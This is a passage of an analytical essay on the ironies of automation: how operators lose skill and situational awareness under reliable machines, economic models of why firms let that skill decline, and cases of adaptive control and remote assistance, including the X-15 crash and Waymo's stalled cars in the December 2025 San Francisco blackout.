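Strauch, who had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's premises with later accidents, including several he had helped investigate. One involved a cruise ship with 4,454 people on board. The captain and the staff captain entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the system's steering limit to silence the alarms, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. As the turns became sharper, the mate switched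 to manual steering, but his corrections made the swings larger. The ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

Bainbridge had predicted this kind of oscillation. However, Strauch doesn't show that the mate's manual steering had worsened over time. The mate did lack vital information about the settings the others had chosen. The accident therefore supports Bainbridge's point about knowing the system's current state more than her point about fading skill.

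In 2010 an oil pipeline burst in Michigan, and controllers in Edmonton, Canada, misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. They thought there was a gap in the flow, which calls for more pressure, so they restarted the pumps twice. Their supervisors accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that calling a supervisor may not help if the supervisor is out of practice too.

Strauch also described how automation can hide an existing lack of skill, a problem Bainbridge had not described. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had earlier failed two flight examinations and passed each on the second attempt. He usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches, but on this aircraft the pilot still had to control the speed. In snow, with nothing visible outside, he let the speed fall too low and the aircraft stalled.

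Cases like these show that the failures Bainbridge described do happen, but not how common they are. Strauch chose them because they fitted her argument, and he gives no count of successful takeovers for comparison. He also acknowledges that accidents have become rarer, apparently because of better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When he wrote, the latest fatal airliner crash there had been in 2013.

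That trend doesn't refute her. If automation cuts failures from 100 to 10 and the operators' success rate in handling them falls from 90% to 60%, accidents drop from 10 to 4, even though each remaining failure is four times as likely to end in an accident.

### Machines that learn

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) extended the argument to AI. She had earlier proposed an "automation conundrum", in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to know what is happening and be able to take over. In her view, a machine's ability to learn doesn't remove this problem as long as people have to make up for its shortcomings, because their role stays the same however engineers produced its behaviour.

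She added five ironies specific to AI. One is that AI is still not very intelligent, but this claim is dated because she based it partly on the ChatGPT of early 2023. The other four could become more serious as AI improves. She argued that people find more capable AI harder to understand, have more trouble compensating for its shortcomings and are less able to judge when a task is beyond it. She also argued that fluent language hides how reliable an answer is.

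Her best evidence is an analysis of 37 studies, which found a very weak correlation between how much people knew about a situation and how much they thought they knew. Someone who has lost track of a process may therefore see no reason to look more closely. She had less evidence about skill, and noted that researchers had done relatively little work on how AI affects it.

Some of Bainbridge's premises apply to learning machines better than others. Manual skill matters little in office work, but Ruth needs it as much as before because her valve works the same way whatever controls it. She still needs time to understand the current state, and her knowledge of an adaptive controller can go out of date because its behavior can change while she is using it. Endsley expected operators to need refresher training for this reason.

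The tasks left to the operator change more. A designer who writes rules can list at least some of the conditions they don't cover, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions missing from the frozen model's training records. Learning may leave Ruth fewer difficult cases, but she will find it harder to recognize them.

Bainbridge's point about checking applies more strongly to a learned model, because Ruth can't check its rules even afterwards and has to rely on the results.

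The premise about quiet displays fits Ruth's reactor but not AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce output faster than people can properly review it and ask for approval so often that users stop paying close attention. Unlike Mackworth's observers, who had too little to look at, these users have too much. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when harmless events come faster, which may be a closer comparison. But those experiments mostly used simple lights and sounds, and reviewing an agent's plan takes much more thought.

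### When the process can stop

Bainbridge limited her own argument. She wrote that a plant should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. If the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown may be good enough. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the process.

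Her concern about takeover therefore applies mainly to processes that are costly or dangerous to stop but fail slowly enough for a person to help. Aircraft often belong in this group. Ruth's reactor would no longer belong in it if a learning controller came with an independent and reliable shutdown system.

Automatic shutdown would still leave Ruth some difficult work, because someone has to find the fault and restart the reactor. But it would remove most of the time pressure, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers without it. Ruth would need her knowledge of the process more than speed, and she could call in someone who knew more.

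### What would refute the argument

A fair test of Bainbridge's main claim would compare people who had supervised a reliable machine for years with people who did the same work by hand every week. Both groups would face a failure without warning. If the supervisors diagnosed the fault and took over as well as the manual workers, without extra training or special help from the machine, the claim would be wrong for that kind of work. The evidence would be stronger if the supervisors had never done the job manually, because former manual operators may still be relying on old skills.

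Evidence against a single premise would weaken the case less, because several of the premises support it independently. Even if manual skill lasted for decades, an operator could still lose track of the process or fail to notice the fault. Proof that skill decays would not be enough to establish the case either, because Ruth might take twice as long to steady the reactor as she once did and still have plenty of time.

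## The case that firms have reasons to let skills decline

Bainbridge thought that the most reliable machines may require the most operator training, but firms have to decide whether to pay for it. In the past two years, economists and management researchers have built several mathematical models of this decision. In these models, a firm can maintain skills or let them decline, and letting them decline is sometimes more profitable.

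A model can show that a sensible firm might let skills decline and which assumptions lead to that result, but not how many firms do so. The numbers below are illustrations, and most don't come from any workplace.

### More output now, less skill later

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker who does part of a task herself and gives the rest to an AI tool. Her output is

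y = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where y is output, S is her present skill and u is the share of the work that goes to the tool, from 0 to 1. She produces (1 − u)S on her own, and the rest comes from working with the tool. Its contribution depends on three numbers. Anyone would gain α from it, however unskilled. The size of β sets how much more a skilled person gains, and γ makes each further bit of AI use less productive than the last.

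Her skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = κ[(1 − u)S̄ − S]

where S̄ is her full skill, the level she would reach by always working unaided, and κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. If she gives a quarter of her work to AI, her skill drifts down towards three quarters of its full level. The whole model rests on this equation, which assumes that using the tool costs practice and never teaches her anything.

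In Caosun and Aral's model, a decision-maker chooses u to maximise all future output, discounted at a yearly rate δ. They first assume that the decision-maker shares the worker's interests and knows exactly how her skill will decline.

The arithmetic is simplest when β is 1. Output is then S + αu − γu², and the best level of AI use doesn't depend on the worker's current skill. If γ is 1, κ is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and full skill is 1, half of any lost skill returns after about 2.3 years of unaided work, and output ten years from now counts for 37% as much as output today.

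At low levels of use, each unit of AI use adds α to today's output. It also reduces practice, which lowers output for years afterwards. The present value of that loss is κ/(κ + δ) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 per unit, so a tool with α below 0.75 isn't worth using. For a better tool, use rises until diminishing returns cancel the remaining gain, at u = (α − 0.75)/2.

| α | Share of work given to AI | Output just after adoption | Long-run skill | Long-run output |
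| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 0.375 | 1.42 | 0.625 | 1.05 |

With α at 1, the tool raises output from 1 to about 1.11 on the day of adoption, but output then falls as the worker loses skill. It drops below its starting level after almost seven years and settles near 0.98. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the early gains still outweigh the later losses, so adopting the tool isn't a mistake. Total discounted output is 10.16 with the tool and 10 without it. The same pattern holds for every α between 0.75 and 1.25. Caosun and Aral conclude that telling firms about skill loss won't prevent it, since a perfectly informed decision-maker still adopts the tool.

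Above 1.25, the long-run result is better than the starting point, and Caosun and Aral count such cases as beneficial. But for manual takeover, the bottom row of the table is the most worrying. The tool keeps output above its old level there, but the worker's own skill has fallen to 0.625. If the tool failed, she would produce 37.5% less than she did before she had it. The equations don't include failures, so they leave out this loss. A firm that expected failures would want to use the tool less than the table suggests, by an amount that depends on how often they happen and how much they cost.

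The assumption that AI use never teaches anything is also doubtful for some work. A programmer who reads good code all day may learn from it, and Caosun and Aral acknowledge that she may gain other skills, such as system design, while her fluency in a programming language fades. Those skills could leave her employer better off in the long run, but they would help less if she had to take over a task she had stopped doing.

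### When a manager chooses for the worker

So far the worker has lost skill but gained enough in return to make the trade worthwhile. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for a worse outcome, in which her lifetime welfare is lower than if AI had never arrived. In their model, a worwho sets her own AI use can't fall into the trap, because she could always have chosen not to use AI. The trap requires that someone else choose how much she uses it, and that this person care less about her skill than she does.

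A firm may let skills decline because its manager is short-sighted. Suppose he expects to stay about three years and discounts the future at 33% a year, while the worker still discounts it at 10%. With α at 1, he has her give 26% of the work to AI, about twice the share she would choose. Output rises to 1.19 and stays above its old level for about four and a half years, by which time he has probably moved on. It then falls towards 0.93. At the worker's discount rate, the arrangement is worth 9.97, slightly less than the 10 she would have had without AI. With these numbers, the trap begins once the manager's discount rate passes 30%.

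Her skill may also have value outside the firm, which a manager has no reason to count. She may want to change employers, run a side business or understand her own field. Even a patient manager would put her in the trap if each unit of skill were worth more to her outside the job than about a sixth of the output it yields at work.

The loss in the example with the impatient manager is only 0.3% of her lifetime value, so with these numbers the trap is real but small. The model also treats the worker's output as her income. This assumption fits a freelancer better than an employee on a fixed salary, whose loss would come later, when she looked for another job or a promotion.

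The effects are larger when β is well below 1, meaning that the tool performs much the same whoever uses it. The least skilled workers then gain the most from the tool and use it the most. This erodes their skill, which makes the tool still more attractive, so they use it more and lose more skill. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, where full skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 end with no skill, while those who start above it climb to 5. A slightly more impatient manager raises that threshold, so a worker who would have reached full skill can end with none. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff.

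Caosun and Aral propose experiments that could prove them wrong. A company could randomly vary how heavily its staff use AI and test their unaided work at the start and every six months. It could also randomly judge some managers on this quarter's results and others on results over several years. Caosun and Aral predict that the managers judged on the quarter will adopt more AI and end up with less skilled staff, but only for tools in the range where adoption causes long-run loss. That range is difficult to find because nobody can observe α or β directly. As a rough sign, they suggest that a tool probably rewards skill if experienced staff use it more than juniors do on the same task.

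### The price of getting someone to check

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argue that keeping a person involved by having her check a machine's work gets more expensive for a firm as the machine improves. They call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simplified version shows why. An insurance clerk reviews claims decisions drafted by AI, and a fraction p of the drafts are wrong. Checking a draft costs her 1 unit of effort and always reveals an error. Her employer can't see whether she checks, so it pays a bonus B whenever the final decision turns out to be correct. If she checks, she ends up with B − 1. If she just clicks "approve", she still earns the bonus whenever the AI was right, which is worth (1 − p)B on average. Checking is worth her while only if

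B − 1 ≥ (1 − p)B

which simplifies to B ≥ 1/p. At an error rate of 10%, the bonus has to be at least 10. At 0.1% it has to be at least 1,000, although checking a draft is no harder than before. The clerk collects nearly all of the bonus for the machine's accuracy, and her own effort changes her pay in only one case in a thousand.

The employer will often decide that this isn't worth paying. Checking prevents an average loss of p times the cost of an error. It is worth the clerk's effort if that loss exceeds 1, but the employer compares it with the whole bonus:

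| Error rate | Bonus needed per draft | Checking is worth the effort if an error costs more than | The employer will pay for it if an error costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose an error costs 50,000 and the AI makes one in every thousand drafts. Checking a draft takes a clerk 1 unit of effort and saves 50 on average, so she would do it if she owned the company. Her employer would have to pay her a bonus of 1,000 to save that 50, so it lets the drafts through unchecked. If it already owes her a salary, it can turn part of that into the bonus, which reduces the extra amount it has to pay.

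Bastani and Cachon's result is more general than this. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate it with a reviewer who chooses how much effort to make. Each further bit of effort is harder for her and catches fewer additional errors. If her pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort still grows at least in proportion to 1/p. They treat Bastani and Cachon's finding as a special case of their own. The simplified version therefore has the right growth rate, but its all-or-nothing check is unrealistic. A real reviewer on a fixed bonus would probably get gradually more careless as the machine improved, rather than stop checking all at once.

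Yin and colleagues also asked whether a cleverer pay scheme, such as a prize for a long run of correct decisions, could avoid the problem. They proved that the cost of any scheme based only on accuracy grows without limit as errors become rarer. But the minimum growth they established is much slower than the growth under simple bonuses. If the reviewer is neutral about risk, it follows the logarithm of 1/p, which only triples when errors fall from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/p itself rises a hundredfold. Real schemes may cost more than this minimum, but the hundredfold rise applies only to the simple bonuses.

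The result also depends on the rule that pay can never fall below zero. If the employer could fine the clerk 1,000 for each error she let through, she would check every draft for a wage of little more than 1. Few employees would accept such a contract or could pay the fine, and in practice a careful clerk would sometimes miss an error and be ruined by the fine.

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors. If the employer plants an error in 5% of the drafts and pays the clerk 20 for each one she finds, checking earns her 1 per draft on average, however good the AI is. The method works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones. It also suits insurance claims better than a chemical reactor, where planting a fault in the live process would be dangerous.

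According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms that don't solve the problem may delay adopting the better system, let it run alone and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. It also recommends machines that are predictably weak at particular tasks. If an AI is wrong on 1% of claims overall but makes all its mistakes in a recognisable tenth of them, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. The clerk then needs a bonus of 10 on those claims and can ignore the others.

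Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, reached a similar result for investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the finance worker does nothing, so the employer has to pay her more to make an effort. Some evidence also supports the behaviour these models assume. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when an AI prediction was confident. But unlike a clerk who simply copies the machine, they gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. A direct test of the contracting paradox would vary the error rate and the bonus separately and measure how many errors people catch. If people kept checking at a low error rate without a larger bonus, money would matter less than the model assumes.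 Ruth, for example, works in the same building as the reactor, so she has to watch it for her own safety as well as for her bonus.

None of this involves skill decay, but a firm that stops paying people to be vigilant also loses some of their skill, because people who approve drafts without reading them aren't practising.

### Whose skills a firm maintains

Neither argument so far covers manual takeover in much detail. Singh and colleagues make it central to their model, in which the firm can treat workers differently according to their skill.

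Their machine has a capability A, which is its output when it works, and a probability π that it fails in a given period. The worker's skill is s, and the model is about workers whose skill is below A. The firm chooses an engagement level h, the share of the work that it routes through her. (Some letters here differ from those in the paper, to avoid a clash with Caosun and Aral's.) Output is then

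A + dh(s − A) when the machine works, and s when it fails

where d is how much influence she has when she takes part. Because s is below A, involving her always lowers output while the machine works. The firm has to recover that cost later, through her skill:

next period's s = s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + ε) − ε](A − s)

Here φ is the speed of learning and ε is the speed of erosion. When h is 0 she only loses skill, and when h is 1 she only gains it. In the second case, she gains most when the machine fails about half the time. Singh and colleagues reason that people learn partly by working alongside a functioning machine and partly by taking over when it fails.

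Her skill holds steady when h equals ε/(φπ + ε). With φ at 0.5 and ε at 0.3, among the values Singh and colleagues use, she needs to take part in 57% of the work if the machine fails 45% of the time. The share rises to 86% at a failure rate of 10% and to 98% at 1%. *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies this formula to radiology and finds that, to preserve its radiologists' unaided skill, a department would have to let them read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from AI.

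These shares are so high because the formula assumes that people learn nothing from reviewing correct output. *The Institutional Window* relaxes that assumption and shows that the required share still rises with reliability unless people learn exactly as much from checking a correct answer as from diagnosing a failure. But if they learn half as much from checking a correct answer, the shares for the same failure rates become 45%, 52% and 54%, so people would need hardly more practice with an almost perfect machine than with a mediocre one. Researchers could measure how much people learn from watching a machine succeed, and the result may determine whether maintaining skill is affordable.

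Suppose first that workers can't leave. The firm then values a worker's skill only because the machine may fail, and it aims for the same skill level in every worker. Involving a novice reduces output more than involving an expert, but it also builds more skill. In the model, these two differences cancel out exactly, so the lost output per unit of skill gained is the same for everyone. Wages limit the target because they rise with skill, and rise faster at higher skill levels. The firm therefore wants someone who can take over adequately at the lowest wage.

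In one of Singh and colleagues' numerical examples, capability is 0.5 and the target is about 0.25. The firm fully involves workers with skill below 0.22 in hands-on work, partly involves those between 0.22 and 0.29, and saves money by letting those above 0.29 lose skill. A worker at 0.40, for example, falls to about 0.38.

If the firm expects a machine that produces better work but fails just as often, the target stays the same, because a person's skill still matters only during failures. If the firm expects fewer failures, the target falls. The numerical example uses failure rates of 45% now and 35% later, far above those of any machine that would make an operator complacent. With the other values unchanged, the firm stops involving anyone once it expects a later failure rate below about 10%.

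That result depends on what a failure costs. In the model, when the machine fails, the firm gets the worker's output for a while instead of the machine's. An explosion would cost Ruth's employer more, so it would keep her in practice even at much lower failure rates, provided that it pays for the damage. In the earlier example, the risk of a $50 million explosion made her worth $1.25 million a year. If the company could expect to pay only $5 million of the damage, with neighbours, insurers and the state bearing the rest, she would be worth $125,000 to it, less than the $150,000 she costs. The company would save money by dropping her, but everyone else would be worse off.

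### When workers can leave

Now suppose two firms compete for the same workers and pay the same wages. Singh and colleagues have in mind large employers with fixed salary bands. A worker then chooses between the jobs partly by how much she would learn in each, so a firm can attract workers by offering hands-on work.

This favours people whose skill is close to the machine's. Involving them reduces output only slightly, and they value additional skill more because wages rise faster at the top. They are more expensive to employ, but under the conditions that Singh and colleagues specify, the firm still favours them. A firm that used to train its novices and neglect its experts now does the opposite. Better capability also starts to matter, because workers can learn more from a more capable machine, which gives the firm more to offer them. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement.

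Worker mobility can reduce training. Economists have argued since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s that firms won't pay for skills that employees can take elsewhere. Singh and colleagues get the same result when workers give little thought to what a job will teach them. Both firms then invest less in training than an employer whose staff couldn't leave. One firm may also train people whom the other then hires.

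Several assumptions make the model more likely to produce these results. In the model, workers who can't leave still receive a wage that rises with their skill, as though other employers were bidding for them. If they didn't, the firm would have less reason to let its experts' skills decline. Skill also erodes in proportion to the gap between the worker and the machine, so someone nearly as good as the machine forgets almost nothing even if she never practises. That seems unlikely for a skill like steadying a reactor by hand.

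Work records could test the predicted reversal if they showed which employees do tasks without AI, how skilled those employees were beforehand and how easily they could change jobs. Researchers could compare firms before and after a legal ban on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival. If Singh and colleagues are right, firms affected by the ban should give more unaided work to their stronger staff than they did before.

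### When workers choose their own effort

In these models, a firm or manager usually decides how much a worker practises. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), the worker chooses how much effort to make, and better AI can still reduce output.

In the model, a worker's total input is her effort plus a contribution that depends on her skill and the AI's help. More input produces more output, with diminishing returns, and effort is unpleasant, so she stops when a little more effort is no longer worth it. Suppose she stops at a total input of 10, with 3 coming from skill, 2 from AI and 5 from effort. If the AI improves and contributes 4, she reaches 10 with an effort of only 3. Her output is the same, but she has worked less and therefore practised less. Better AI raises her output only after her effort has fallen to zero.

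Lower effort can then reduce skill across the workforce. In a simple example, half the staff are skilled and produce 10 each, while the other half produce 6 each, for an average of 8. AI raises everyone's output by 0.5, but people also make less effort, so fewer become or stay skilled and the skilled share falls to 30%. The average drops to 7.7, even though AI helps each person at their current skill level. A company that tested the tool on some staff for a month would see only the 0.5 gain.

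Unreliable AI can cause a loss even if nobody's skill changes. If the worker above chooses an effort of 3 and the AI then contributes nothing, her total input is 6. With the older, weaker AI, she would have made an effort of 5 and reached 8. Better AI doesn't always cause a loss, because a worker who knows the tool is unreliable will make some extra effort as insurance. Aouad and colleagues show that average output falls when the returns to additional input decline at an accelerating rate.

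This appears to contradict Caosun and Aral, in whose model a worker who makes her own choices can't end up worse off over her lifetime. Much of the difference comes from what she can choose. Caosun and Aral let her decide how much AI to use, including none, while Aouad and colleagues fix the level of AI help and let her decide only how hard to work. Aouad and colleagues also focus mainly on output, and a worker can be happy with an arrangement that lowers output because she gets to work less.

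In both models, a workforce can split into high-skill and low-skill groups, but for different reasons. In Caosun and Aral's model, the split occurs because less skilled workers rely on the tool more. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, it occurs because workers differ in how well they handle unreliable AI output. Skilled workers can judge that output better, so above a certain level of AI help they may put in more effort than unskilled workers and pull further ahead. Records of who uses the tool, and how much of their own work they add, could help distinguish between these explanations.

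Singh and colleagues predict that a firm with a more capable machine will give workers more hands-on work if they can leave, whereas Aouad and colleagues predict that workers will respond to a more capable machine by making less effort. An employer could test both predictions by introducing a more capable model that fails as often as the old one, then recording how much work the firm assigns to people and how carefully they do it. Both predictions could be right, in which case the firm would be paying for practice that its staff did carelessly.

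## Whether machines that adapt still need people to step in

Singh and colleagues represent the machine's failures with a single probability, which learning may well lower. But learning also changes what Ruth will have to do when her controller fails, which the probability doesn't describe. Some failures become rarer, some stay hidden for longer, and some happen only because the machine adapts.

### Conditions unlike the training data

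A trained model is reliable only in conditions like those in its examples. Suppose Ruth's reactor gives off 100 units of heat at 180 °C and the heat doubles with every 20-degree rise. The plant's records cover temperatures from 170 to 190 °C. A straight line fits the heat to within about 6% over that range, so a model that has learned the line will pass any test engineers draw from the same records. At 220 °C the line predicts about 250 units, but the reactor gives off 400, so a controller using the model opens the coolant valve much too little.

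An adaptive controller can correct the line only after it has collected some data under the new conditions. That might be soon enough if the reactor's temperature drifted upwards over several days, but a runaway reaction could leave only minutes to respond. Engineers can also train the controller on simulated emergencies, provided somebody has thought of them and knows how the reactor would behave.

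Companies that run driverless vehicles handle unfamiliar situations partly by having people advise the software remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives an unusual road closure as an example. Its staff can offer information or advice, which the truck's software acts on only if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo's remote assistance works similarly, according to the company's letter to US Senator Edward Markey. When the software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a request to an agent, who may confirm what is happening or suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent usually replies within seconds and then takes a request from another car, and nobody watches the first car between its requests.

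Remote assistance therefore needs judgement more than driving skill, and the agent has to apply it to a street she wasn't watching a moment before. The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from his office, describes a case that federal investigators examined, in which a Waymo car relied on wrong information from an agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it couldn't settle itself.

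### A fault hidden by compensation

Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, as Bainbridge put it, and it did so with Ruth's blocked cooling pipes. A worn valve shows how long a failure can stay hidden. Suppose her controller starts with a valve command of 50%, which provides 50 units of cooling. The valve then loses 5 percentage points of effectiveness a week, and the controller raises the command to make up for it.

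| Week | Valve command | Effectiveness lost | Cooling delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 75% | 25 | 50 |
| 9 | 95% | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 11 | 100% | 55 | 45 |

For ten weeks the cooling and the reactor's temperature stay constant, while the reserve shrinks from 50 units to zero. The trouble may also start before week 11. If a batch in week 9 needs 60 units of cooling, the valve can supply only 55, and Ruth might reasonably blame the batch, even though the valve could easily have supplied 60 when it was new.

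Ordinary feedback is enough to produce this table. Adaptation can remove another clue, the difference between the predicted and actual output. In week 2, a frozen model still predicts that a command of 60% will give 60 units. The actual output is 50, so an alarm set to sound at a difference of 10 would go off that week. An adaptive model that re-estimates the valve's effect every week would already have allowed for the previous week's wear. The difference would therefore never be more than 5, and the same alarm would stay silent even after the cooling started to fall.

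A fairly simple remedy is an alarm on the command itself. Set at 70%, it would sound in week 4, seven weeks before the cooling drops. Engineers could also run a frozen copy of the original model beside the adaptive one for comparison. Bainbridge similarly recommended that automatic systems monitor unusual movements in the variables they control, and she wanted such systems to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. However, the command may also rise for harmless reasons, such as warmer cooling water in summer, so somebody still has to interpret the alarm. Ruth's most useful skill here is recognising wear from several weeks of valve settings, and she does not need to do this quickly if the alarm comes early.

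### The X-15 accident

A machine can also adapt badly while all its parts are working as designed. The best-known case in aviation is the loss of an X-15, an American experimental rocket plane, on 15 November 1967. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA paper, notes that this was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system. The system, Honeywell's MH-96, adjusted its own gain, the strength of its response to a given error. The gain has to be high in thin air, where control surfaces have little effect, but the same gain can move the aircraft too violently in thick air. The MH-96 raised its gain until it detected an oscillation beginning, then reduced it slightly, which kept the gain close to the highest usable setting.

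The trouble began during the climb, when electrical interference from an onboard experiment disturbed the controls and distracted the pilot, Major Michael Adams. The aircraft's nose then drifted away from its direction of travel. Investigators thought that Adams had misread an instrument that could show either of two quantities, and that his corrections therefore turned the nose further. He may also have had vertigo. Staff on the ground couldn't warn him because they had no display of the aircraft's heading. The accident board recommended installing one, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. At 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, the X-15 went into a spin.

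*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces what happened next second by second. The aircraft came out of the spin, helped by Adams's use of the controls, its natural stability or both. It was still diving steeply but was high enough to recover. The MH-96 should have reduced its gain as the air thickened, but the aircraft began to pitch up and down, and the oscillation prevented the reduction. Once the commands called for faster movement than the control surfaces could produce, each correction arrived late and added to the next swing. The swings grew until the aircraft broke up, and Adams died. NASA's engineers had encountered this limit on control-surface speed before the system first flew, according to the NASA Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*.

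The errors of the pilot, Adams, therefore help explain the spin, but the adaptive system turned a dive he might have survived into one that broke up the aircraft. The electrical fault hampered both Adams and the system. More practice at manual control might have prevented the spin, but it probably wouldn't have helped at the end, because the accelerations incapacitated him. Protection against a failure like this has to be automatic. For example, a separate device could detect the oscillation and switch the controller to a fixed, lower gain.

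One accident is weak evidence of how dangerous adaptive control is. The X-15s made 199 flights, according to The Aviationist (2017), and this was the 65th by the aircraft with the MH-96. If every flight had been equally risky, the programme's only fatal accident would still have had about a one-in-three chance of happening to that aircraft. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014) called the crash the only aerospace accident to kill a crew in a vehicle with adaptive flight control, though few crewed vehicles have had such control.

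Control theory has also improved. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the conditions of the accident in a simulation and designed an adaptive controller whose stability they could prove. Their design addresses runaway oscillation. Like any such proof, theirs depends on how well the mathematical model matches the aircraft, and the controller can't stop a pilot from misreading an instrument.

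### The San Francisco power cut

Each failure so far involves one machine and one operator. A company can also have thousands of machines share a small group of helpers, which works well as long as the machines need help at different times.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes asks a human agent to confirm that it can go and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

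Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had ordinary causes such as traffic. Signals had been failing since noon, but the cars had little trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above their usual level. Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m.

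The city's account gives a better idea of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that its records weren't designed to measure these effects and that it can't fully separate them from the effects of the power cut, though it thinks it missed many incidents.

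The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says people had to retrieve at least 63 robotaxis by hand. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The company doesn't publish how many requests the agents receive, but hypothetical rates show how a well-staffed service can still fail.

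If each car normally sends one request per hour of driving and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer, the fleet sends 50 requests a minute, enough to keep 25 agents busy. The 70 agents on duty can answer 140 a minute, almost three times the average demand. If the cars' requests are independent, the number in any minute will usually fall between 36 and 64, so a queue will almost never form.

During a power cut, the requests are no longer independent. Suppose 800 cars in the dark area each drive for only four minutes between requests. They send 200 requests a minute, and the other 2,200 cars send about 37. The total of 237 is far more than the agents can answer, so a queue forms. It stops growing only because waiting cars don't send new requests. At these rates, the queue levels off when each reply takes about three and a half minutes, with nearly half of the 800 cars standing still at any moment.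 If all the cars share the same agents, those in other cities wait just as long for a reply.

To keep up with the requests, the company would need about 120 agents, and about 95 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It would be reluctant to pay for them, for the reasons that apply to Ruth. Waymo could probably call in more staff, but they might arrive after the cars have blocked the streets.

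Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The agents' work had changed as well as increased. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents released them could matter. An agent who handles one car at a time may answer each correctly and still leave the street jammed. To clear it, someone has to see the whole street and decide which car should move first, a skill that agents don't practise by answering single questions.

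### Whether calls for help are becoming rarer

Waymo says in its letter to Senator Edward J. Markey that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent replies. But it gives no figures, which it treats as trade secrets. None of the seven companies Markey questioned would say how often people intervene, according to his office. Yokogawa's account of the Fadhili gas plant doesn't say how often people intervene there either.

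Waymo's published staffing figures show that its agents aren't secretly driving the cars. The cars travel over four million miles a week, with 70 agents on duty around the clock. That is about 340 miles for each hour an agent works, more than ten times as far as a person could drive in an hour of city traffic. The figures don't show how often the cars need advice, because a reply takes so little time.

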